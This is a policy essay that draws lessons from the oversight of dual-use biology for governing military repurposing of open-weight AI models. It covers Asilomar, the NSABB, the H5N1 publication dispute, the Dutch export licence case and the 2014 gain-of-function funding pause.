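# Lessons from dual-use life science oversight for governing military repurposing of open models

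## What dual use means in biology and in AI

A technology or piece of research is dual use if it can serve two kinds of purpose. Biologists and governments have argued over dual use since the 1970s, when researchers first joined DNA from different organisms, and they have tried advisory boards, funding pauses, limits on publication and a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and armed forces have begun adapting these open models for military work, in some cases against the developer's terms. Biology is an obvious place to look for ways to oversee this. How much of its experience applies depends partly on which of two meanings "dual use" has, because an argument that is sound for one can fail for the other.

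### Civil and military, beneficial and harmful

The older meaning comes from arms control. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), written by a committee that the geneticist Gerald Fink chaired, defines dual-use technologies as those "intended for civilian application that can also be used for military purposes". Nuclear physics is the standard example. During the Cold War the United States and its NATO allies coordinated their export controls to keep such technology from the Soviet Union. These controls were meant to limit who had the technology, and the people running them did not think military use was wrong in itself. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 review of American policy, "dual use" could even be a compliment for military research that led to civilian products.

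Fink's committee used the term differently. It described a "dual use dilemma" in biotechnology, where the same techniques serve both "human betterment" and bioterrorism. This usage separates good purposes from bad ones, and it doesn't much matter whether the person with the bad purpose is in the military.

Terrorism did the most to move life-science policy from the older meaning of dual use, which concerned rival armies buying civilian equipment, to the newer one. In the 1990s, the bombing of the World Trade Center and the attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo made officials worry about mass casualties. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Earlier that year, Australian researchers had published a study of an altered mouse virus, and some security specialists saw such papers as a roadmap for terrorists.

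The older meaning also fitted biology badly for a legal reason. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons for every state that joined. After that, an army could still have a legitimate interest in vaccines or detectors, but no government could openly claim one in the weapons themselves. Fink's committee noticed that, as a side effect, few American biologists knew anything of their country's past weapons work, while physicists had done weapons research for the government almost continuously since the Second World War. Biologists came to the subject late and with little practice in dealing with security agencies.

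American officials brought the phrase into AI policy in its newer meaning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model". *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses the same definition. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The order classed one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human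 control.

None of those three examples covers an army that adapts a downloaded model to summarise intelligence reports. Yet this is a textbook case of dual use in the arms-control sense. It is also a case of military repurposing, which means adapting a model built for general or civilian use to the work of an armed force or its suppliers. Whether such an adaptation is harmful depends on whose army it is and who is judging. Biology's rules developed around a use that nearly every government condemns, at least in public. Governments have no comparable agreement about armies using language models, and most large ones want the capability for themselves.

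### Asilomar and the missing subject

Accounts of scientists governing dangerous research tend to begin with Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew how dangerous the new hybrids might be. The halt gave scientists time to meet, and 155 people, 21 of them from the press, gathered at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. At the final session the participants voted by show of hands on amendments to a draft statement. The great majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead, provided that each experiment had containment built into its design. The meeting could not enforce its recommendations,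 but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of the research, turned them into guidelines and made following them a condition of funding.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Four of the programme's five subject areas dealt with the biology of the organisms and molecules in question, and weapons might have come up only in the fifth, "ethical and legal concerns". Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, acknowledged the criticism that participants had ignored biological warfare. He answered that the prospect, like gene therapy and modified crops, lay far in the future, and that a three-day meeting had to deal with the hazards of experiments that people were already planning.

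Historians give other reasons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the new treaty seemed to have dealt with the matter. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a South Seattle Emerald newspaper column summarising a *Nature* article, presents the treaty as closer to a pretext. It says the organisers ruled the topic out because they feared alarmist overreactions, although a statement accompanying the final declaration weakly mentioned biological warfare. In an email quoted in *spineless again*, by the advocacy group Biosafety Now, Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering policy, calls the conference a political event meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. She argues that Berg and his colleagues therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses out of it.

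These accounts give different motives for the same fact. Berg's explanation has held up least well, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The organisers could hardly have known this, and Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that fear of deliberate misuse had been easing while Washington and Moscow made progress on a ban. Even so, Asilomar is a much better precedent for preventing accidents among people who want to prevent them than for dealing with a state that secretly intends to use the technology for weapons.

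Participants also did not discuss money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a key technique, but he kept quiet about it. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. By contrast, everyone knows that AI companies writing their own rules for releasing models have a commercial stake.

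### The Fink report and an advisory board

For the next 25 years, American oversight of this research was mostly about laboratory safety. The 2004 Fink report proposed extending it to deliberate misuse. Someone could steal a dangerous organism from a laboratory, or use published results, knowledge or techniques to make a new one. Guards and locks help prevent theft, but they can't prevent the misuse of knowledge that has already been published.

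The committee's main proposal was therefore to review experiments before anyone carried them out. Timing mattered because findings have usually spread through conferences and conversations by the time a manuscript reaches a journal. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a disease agent more lethal or defeat a vaccine. Both examples are defined by the result, whatever the organism. Researchers planning such a study would need approval from the institutional biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at some 400 American institutions, so the proposal needed no new bureaucracy. The committee preferred that scientists and journals govern publication voluntarily rather than have the government regulate it. The National Research Council warned that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect because biological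 information and tools were so widely spread, and the committee wanted an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere.

In 2005 the US government acted on another of the committee's recommendations and set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board advises the health secretary, the director of the NIH and the heads of other agencies that fund or conduct life-science research. It has no legal authority to stop publication. This reflects a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985 and later administrations have reaffirmed. Under the directive, fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and the government uses classification when national security requires control of federally funded work. The directive provides no category between classified and open that an advisory board could enforce.

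The board's first case showed the limits of its advisory role. In September 2005 it reviewed papers on the 1918 influenza virus, recommended publication, and asked for added language about the benefits to public health. *Science* printed its paper without the changes. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, wrote that officials deserve a thoughtful hearing but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" merely because they find it sensitive. He argued that the government should classify a paper if it is too dangerous to print.

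The board had more lasting influence on vocabulary. Almost any life-science research could count as dual use in the newer meaning, so a rule covering all of it would be useless. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC): work that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the class most. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace the federal policies that built on this idea through 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. President Trump rescinded the 2024 policy in 2025, and a policy of July 2026 now bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

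### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on a great many examples and adjusting the weights until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights, along with the code and computers to run them, has the working model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send in questions through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, which makes the model an open model, or open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the word "open" can overstate what is released, because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. These omissions hardly matter for military repurposing, because the weights are the part someone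 needs to adapt the model.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the model, because they can run it on their own hardware without sending any data back. It also cannot revoke access. A hosting site may delete the files, but anyone with a copy can still share it. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through a file-sharing network that no single party controls. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and the old copies keep working.

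People can adapt an open model in ways its developer never intended, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset to specialise it in a subject, a language or a style of work. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it can weaken the developer's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it.

Distillation achieves a similar end by training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It needs only the other model's outputs, not its weights, so it can draw on closed models as well as open ones.

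The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. NTIA officials note that users also get round the safeguards of closed models, and that very large open models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work. Developers can also choose something between fully open and fully closed, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages. Many attach a licence with an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses, though such terms are hard to enforce.

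Neither publishing a paper nor publishing a model's weights can be undone. But the reader of a paper on a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and a government can try to control each of these. Someone who downloads a model already has the finished product, though they need computers to run it.

### Who adapts the models, and how to tell whether a rule has carried over

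Developers and governments worry most about rival armed forces adapting open models. The best-known example is ChatBIT, a chatbot that Chinese military researchers reportedly built on Meta's Llama model even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. A court order or a cancelled licence would do little to stop a foreign military laboratory that already has the files.

The comparison with biology is harder to apply when the military user is the developer's own government. The American agencies that oversaw risky life-science research had no lawful biological weapons programme that could use it. A government that sets rules for open models may also want to use them through its defence ministry, and it can lift a restriction or ask the developer for an exemption.

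Contractors, the companies that build products for armed forces, are the easiest to reach because they have contracts to lose and are subject to the courts. But a contractor working for its own government usually does what that government wants.

A mechanism from biology has carried over to open models if an equivalent exists for AI models, binds the people who could cause the harm, and has changed at least one outcome. The first condition is the easiest to establish because companies and governments have produced many boards, frameworks and licences.

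Binding the right people is harder, because it requires some power over them through law, money or control of something they need. American DURC policy would meet this test only in part, even in the life sciences, because it covers institutions that take federal money but not private companies without it, amateur biologists or laboratories abroad.

The outcome test requires at least one documented change, such as a paper that authors revised, a project that a funder stopped or a release that a company delayed. The bar is deliberately low because prevented harm leaves few traces. Between 2005 and 2012, the NSABB reviewed six manuscripts. The National Academies reported that some observers took this small number as a sign that there was no great problem, while others thought reviewers were missing the problematic work. The Academies' committee could not settle the question because journals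 do not pool records of what they reject. One publisher of several microbiology journals told the committee that it had rejected no manuscripts solely over DURC.

The tests can also come apart. No law stood behind the moratorium of 1974, and by Berg's account every scientist observed it.

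## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSABB's hardest case began in September 2011, six years after the board reviewed the 1918 influenza papers. At a conference in Malta, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had independently reached a similar result. Influenza researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, so both results suggested that the virus could become able to cause a human pandemic.

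H5N1 rarely passes between people, and nearly everyone known to have caught it had been in close contact with infected poultry. But it is often fatal. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. The death rate among all infections is probably lower, because mild ones often go unconfirmed.

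The NIH had paid for both projects to learn whether H5N1 could evolve this way in nature. The answer would help governments decide whether to spend more on vaccines and surveillance or put the money toward other threats. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*, so each manuscript was going to a publisher outside the country where his team had done the work.

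### Two reviews and two answers

In October 2011 the board reviewed both manuscripts and concluded that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It advised the authors and editors to print the general findings but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. It also wanted scientists with a legitimate reason to see the full text to be able to do so, which is known as need-to-know access. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the board, adopted the advice and made it public in December. Officials promised to work on a secure system for sharing the omitted details, and both journals voluntarily held the papers back.

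In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other prominent influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, an article on the controversy, gives the planned length as 60 days. Koos van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, dates the end of the pause to January 2013.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group of influenza and public health experts in February. They recommended publishing both papers in full and explaining to the public why the work mattered and how the laboratories had kept it safe. At the same meeting, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The NIH asked them to add this material to revised manuscripts, and HHS recalled the board for a closed session on 29 and 30 March, which was to include a classified security briefing.

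This time the board unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The majority wanted his data, methods and conclusions published, but only after he made some scientific clarifications, and without any added information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and transmissible.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasoning on each side. The members began with a presumption in favour of openness and would support restricting results only if someone could directly misuse them to cause a significant danger in the near term, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers did not meet this standard, mainly because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air. These members also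 expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. Pandemic planning depends on countries sharing information freely, and they worried that redaction would make the United States seem to be keeping useful findings from places where the virus was circulating.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript by Fouchier but, unlike the majority, thought the virus appeared as pathogenic as the strain it came from. They also thought the paper would help someone misuse the work in the near term. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had used less virulent strains. The dissenters doubted the benefits as well. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so searching for the changes seen in the laboratory could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a newly transmissible strain before it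 spread, a doubt that Paul Keim, the board's chairman, had expressed earlier.

The members therefore disagreed about a matter of fact as much as about how to weigh risks. Eighteen voting members had read the manuscript and questioned its author, and still could not agree on how dangerous the virus was. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, notes that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, which supports the majority's view. But he adds that if the virus was milder than people first feared, publishing the paper was less risky and less useful, since any pandemic it warned of would probably not be severe.

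### Why redaction collapsed

The board attributed its second decision to the revised manuscripts, new epidemiological information and the classified briefing. Gottron and Shea observe that it never said how much weight it gave each consideration. Board member Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, described a further reason in GBH's radio report *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). He said the government had at first led the board to believe it could share the details with people who needed them. In March, officials told members that "legal and security impediments" made this impossible. The board could then recommend publishing everything or nothing, and because it presumed in favour of openness, this pushed it strongly towards publishing.

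Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to the NIH in April that a flawed review process had produced flawed decisions, and the NIH replied by letter. Imperiale's account supports at least part of the complaint. The board had chosen a middle course in the autumn, but officials ruled it out before the second vote.

American export law caused much of the trouble. The Commerce Department controls exports of listed technologies, including technical information about dangerous pathogens, and violators face fines or prison. Most academic science avoids these controls through an exemption for "fundamental research", work that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Gottron and Shea explain that government-sponsored research falls outside the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on export controls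 and science, told GBH that the exemption also lapses when researchers agree to limit access, whatever their reason. Fouchier and Kawaoka had therefore exposed their results to export control by agreeing to the board's request for limited distribution.

A need-to-know system would have had to send the full text to scientists and health officials in many countries, and each transfer could require an export licence. Showing the text to a foreign researcher inside the United States could also require one, because the law counts that as an export. The board faced this problem at its March meeting, where the foreign experts could read the revised papers only because the American and Dutch governments had issued special export licences. Even with the licences, the experts were shown only paper copies, which they had to hand back.

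Gottron and Shea also list unanswered questions about running the system, including who would store the restricted text, how that body would vet researchers at the time and in later years, and what penalty would stop a reader from passing on the details or publishing work that built on them. The system also could not have restricted what Fouchier had already told the conference in Malta.

Redaction also caused diplomatic difficulties. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of research on them. The WHO experts feared that countries would become less willing to send samples if they were denied the results. Enemark adds a problem under the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that a government that hides from other states a method it considers relevant to weapons invites suspicion that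 it wants the method for itself.

Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal investment might overcome these serious obstacles. The US government already kept restricted databases and vetted the people who handled the most dangerous pathogens. When the board voted for publication, it also urged the government to build a need-to-know system quickly, because findings too dangerous to publish widely would probably emerge "in the very near future". The dissenters agreed with the majority on this point.

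Enemark proposes an alternative for European governments, which had faced the same choice between censorship and full publication. A government could license researchers to send complete results to named recipients, then share the findings with every member of the Biological Weapons Convention to show that it was hiding nothing. This sharing gives up much of the protection against hostile states, which can belong to the convention and still run secret weapons programmes, as the Soviet Union did. The plan would work better against terrorists, who were the board's main worry.

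Under a need-to-know system for research results, anyone who reads a method then knows it, and no licence can change that. The AI companies that now offer their strongest models only to selected organisations are in a better position, because a customer can use a model without holding its weights.

### The Dutch licence

One of the two papers was still held up after the American side was settled. Dutch officials had come to the case late, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* reports that many of them wanted to block publication but lacked the legal means. They saw an export licence as their only tool. In a September 2012 letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cabinet members told the lower house of parliament that the country had no policy for dual-use research at any stage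 from application to publication. They also lacked a complete list of the places that held risky pathogens.

The licence requirement came from Regulation 428/2009, the European Union's rules on exporting items with both civil and military uses. Dutch officials were thus applying the older, arms-control meaning of dual use to a problem that the Americans had treated under the newer one. The regulation's list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them, and the rules counted sending information electronically outside the EU as export. On this reading, Fouchier would be exporting controlled technology by submitting his manuscript to *Science*. According to Enemark, no European government had previously required a permit to submit a paper to an international journal. A ministry spokeswoman said exporting without a permit could bring up to six years in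 prison or a fine of €78,000.

The Dutch government had to act before Fouchier formally submitted the paper to *Science*. He told GBH that the journal would then have a First Amendment right to publish it, and that the government wanted to use export control to prevent this. He believed his work was basic research and needed no export licence. After officials met foreign scientists and security experts behind closed doors in The Hague, he applied for one under protest. Henk Bleker, the responsible member of the government, granted the licence on 27 April 2012. His ministry said he had weighed freedom of research, health and safety, and had taken into account the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it.

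Erasmus still wanted a ruling on whether the government had the right to demand a licence. The government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, and Erasmus sued. The regulation made exceptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research, and Fouchier's side claimed both exceptions. His lawyer argued that the methods were well known and that the team had only tried to understand how an influenza virus could become transmissible between mammals.

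On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The regulation existed to stop the spread of weapons, so the judges read its exceptions narrowly. They found that the study went beyond known methods, and they took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. They also ruled that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the research was not basic. The court added that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because this would weaken states' duty under a UN Security Council resolution to stop biological weapons from spreading.

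Under this reasoning about novelty, the public-domain exception would protect hardly any paper that a good journal wanted to print, since journals choose papers partly for their novelty. Fouchier told CIDRAP News, in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits across the EU. He also thought the list was arbitrary. It omitted H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China that year, so he expected the ruling to have no effect on his planned work with it. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that export licences were meant for tangible things that appear clearly on a list, and that applying them to a manuscript was a big departure.

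The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling in 2015, almost certainly on 18 June. Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, gives that date and cites the judgment by its case number. Enemark also gives 18 June, but Van der Bruggen gives 22 June and Arms Control Law gives 15 July.

The appeal judges decided the case on procedure alone. They held that the Haarlem court should never have heard the claim, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had nothing left to sue over. They did not rule on whether his research was basic, or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper at all. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that, as far as he knew, neither court had considered what happens when a researcher publishes in a Dutch or other European journal that readers elsewhere can open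 online. Conference talks raise the same difficulty.

In practice the government kept its rule. Ministers told parliament in October 2015 that the judgment left the export control system in place and that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*, 2015). Van der Bruggen said that scientists and their lawyers took the same view. A researcher who wanted a ruling on the merits would have to go to court before applying for a licence, or after being refused one, and accept a delay that could last years. Few people whose careers depend on publishing would do that. The case is the clearest example of a government treating scientific information as an export, an approach that governments have since tried with model weights.

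### Late review by separate authorities

When the board first saw the manuscripts, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The NIH had funded both teams, but according to Gottron and Shea it did not know that the results raised dual-use concerns until the teams submitted their papers. Fink's committee had recommended in 2004 that such experiments be reviewed before they began. The US government moved towards this with a DURC policy dated 28 March 2012, the day before the board's second meeting.

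Rules had governed the work from the start, but they dealt mostly with keeping the virus inside the laboratory. Erasmus had upgraded its containment for the project and had to meet both Dutch and American requirements, and van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking the rules. Fouchier had also served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and had consulted the code when he began. Such a code makes scientists think about misuse but doesn't specify whether a particular experiment is acceptable. An earlier review might not have been enough either, because the team was surprised that the work succeeded. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences therefore advised researchers to consider misuse when they apply for funding and again as results come in.

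As with the 1918 papers, the NSABB could only advise. HHS had no authority over publishers and had once before failed to sway a publisher over a paper that raised security concerns. *Nature* chose to delay Kawaoka's paper. Its editors commissioned an independent assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and they insisted that the decision to publish was theirs alone. The board's advice still held up both papers for months and led their authors to revise them. It worked because the journals and scientists were willing to cooperate and cared about their standing with funders and the public.

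Finally, two governments judged the same research under different laws. The United States considered whether journals should publish the papers, while the Netherlands had to decide whether Fouchier could send his abroad. On 20 April 2012 the American government announced that it agreed with the board's new advice, but Fouchier's paper stayed blocked for another week. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. If Bleker had refused the licence, he would have stopped Fouchier's paper, but *Nature* would still have published Kawaoka's, on the same question, a few days later.

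### How journals and preprint servers screen now

Journal editors had been screening for this kind of risk since 2003, when many of them voluntarily agreed to weigh whether submitted papers could help someone make a weapon and to reject papers on those grounds if necessary. The US government was considering its own rules at the time. After the H5N1 case, *Nature*'s editors said they would not in future consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting who could read it, so they would have to either publish a paper in full or reject it.

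Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was more open to restriction, but only if a system existed to get the full text to those who needed it. Enemark cites researchers who surveyed 127 editors in 27 countries and predicted that editors in general would also be reluctant to withhold a paper unless someone could identify the legitimate readers and deliver the details to them.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe today's screening as weak, especially for preprints, which scientists post online before peer review. Between 2017 and 2019, several journals tested a reporting framework that required authors to disclose any DURC oversight of their work. Authors did this only at the point of publication, in a free-text box that gave editors little idea of how anyone had assessed the risk. BioRxiv, a large preprint server for biology, also screens submissions,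 but it puts speed ahead of deeper risk assessment, so researchers can post work there without facing a journal's stricter review. Sharma and colleagues add that neither the journals nor bioRxiv have meaningfully updated their DURC policies since generative AI became widely used.

In their own study, they tried to measure how much sensitive material appears on bioRxiv. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and, using only the titles and abstracts, searched for terms from official control lists and policies. This left 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. They then had GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria covering DURC, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and a looser group of markers they devised themselves. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged any paper whose average reached 3 on at least one criterion.

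They flagged 232 of the 1,000, including 114 on the DURC criteria. If the same share held for all papers that passed the keyword search, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1 per cent of the preprints in the collection. This estimate is rough because the 1,000 papers were the newest rather than a random sample, and the search misses papers that use different words.

The scores are less reliable than the count makes them seem. The researchers also scored 500 preprints that had not passed the keyword search, and these averaged close to zero, so the method can at least tell relevant biology from the rest. But a second model gave the papers that had passed an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16, so the number of flagged papers evidently depends a great deal on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1's repeated scores also did not agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria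 to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. No large group of human experts has checked the results.

A flag shows only that a title or abstract touches on a sensitive subject, often for good public health reasons, not that the paper would help anyone do harm. The study didn't examine the submissions that bioRxiv's own screeners had rejected, so it can't show how well they screen. It does make a fair case that software could pick out a small share of papers for people to read more closely, at a scale no advisory board could manage.

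Sharma and colleagues recommend publishing open summaries of research while controlling access to high-risk methods. The NSABB asked for nearly the same thing in 2011. A preprint server that tried this would face the same questions about who vets the readers and how export law treats results that are not open to everyone.

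## The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding

The argument over the bird flu papers was mostly about whether to publish existing results. Two years later, the US government considered whether to fund such experiments in the first place. On 17 October 2014, the White House announced that agencies would release no new money for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, until the government had a policy for it.

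Most gain-of-function research is routine work in which biologists add or remove traits to find out what a gene does, and few of the results could hurt anyone. The dispute concerned the small part of the field in which researchers make a pathogen more dangerous to learn how that might happen in nature.

### The researchers' own halt and the accidents of 2014

Influenza researchers had already halted H5N1 transmission experiments voluntarily in 2012, for a planned 60 days that stretched to about a year. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), officials used the time to strengthen oversight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the NIH issued new safety guidelines for dangerous bird flu strains, and in February 2013 HHS adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund projects that might make such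 a virus spread through the air between mammals. The halt therefore ended with a rule in place, but one that covered only bird flu.

Accidents in government laboratories reopened the debate over gain-of-function research in the summer of 2014. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two of them. In June, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing that an earlier procedure had killed them. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of smallpox virus in an ordinary cold room. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the anthrax mistake may have exposed up to 75 people and that there were 16 forgotten smallpox vials. Another accident involved bird flu.

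The NSABB later noted that none of these accidents happened during a gain-of-function experiment. But the government had learned that its own laboratories were less reliable than it had assumed, so it reasonably reconsidered the most dangerous work done in any laboratory. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the CDC's mistake mainly endangered its staff. The same mistake with an influenza virus made more contagious by researchers might have caused infections far beyond the building.

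### What stopped and what continued

The U.S. Government (2014) defined the pause by expected results. It covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. MERS and SARS are coronaviruses that can cause severe respiratory illness. Officials chose these three viruses because they could start a pandemic. Researchers could still study natural strains if the tests were unlikely to enhance them, and could continue computer modelling and work on isolated genes.

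According to a U.S. Government question-and-answer sheet from November 2014, agencies stopped relevant work already under way on federal contracts, but only asked scientists with federal grants and those without federal funding to pause theirs voluntarily.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists running them to ask whether the definition applied. The final count was 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by declaring in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The NIH began using this power within two months, and by mid-December it had exempted five studies of MERS in mice and two of influenza (NPR, 2014). The definition covered these studies because adapting a virus to mice enhances it in a mammal, but researchers need infected animals to test drugs and vaccines. Francis Collins, then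 the NIH's director, later said that 10 of the 21 projects had received money through exemptions, which left 11 paused, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

Critics argue that the NIH also allowed work it should have stopped. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by an advocacy group, describes an informal committee of NIH scientists that advised on which proposals the pause covered. The agency decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later caused worse disease in mice carrying human genes, and critics have accused officials of giving Congress false testimony about the work. The dispute is hard to settle because the test depended on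 what someone could reasonably have expected beforehand, and the people applying it worked for the agency funding the research.

### From a pause to a review

The October 2014 announcement included a plan for ending the pause. The NSABB would study the risks and benefits and draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a public conference on them, and the government would then write a policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three.

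Much of the pause was spent on analysis. The NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and paid separately for a study of the ethics. Gryphon's report ran to 1,100 pages, according to *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), a statement to the Senate by a former head of science policy at the NIH. She also counts six public meetings of the NSABB and two symposia at the National Academies.

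The NSABB concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. The board recommended a special review of such proposals before they were funded, and it accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risk. It also asked the government to find a way to extend oversight to American companies and privately funded laboratories.

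In January 2017 the White House issued guidance that followed most of this advice, and on 19 December HHS published its own version, the Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens. People usually call it P3CO, after the phrase "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" in the title of the White House guidance. NIH (2017) lifted the pause the same day. HHS left the phrase "gain of function" out of the framework because virologists had long complained that it covered much harmless research.

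Under P3CO, the agency considering a grant first decides whether it can reasonably anticipate that the project will create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it refers the proposal to a group of HHS officials from several disciplines. They ask, among other things, whether the science is sound, whether the pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. Their recommendation does not bind the agency, which makes the final decision and can attach conditions to the grant. Natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development are exempt.

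The requirement about safer methods is weaker than it looks. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of these experiments, pointed out that some questions "cannot be answered safely". A scientist who asks one of them meets the requirement automatically. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that reviewers only had to find the risks "justified" in comparison with the benefits, a standard he called "insufficient to protect the public". CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that others noticed the framework did not settle how journals should report the findings, the problem that had started the controversy.

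### Four projects in seven and a half years

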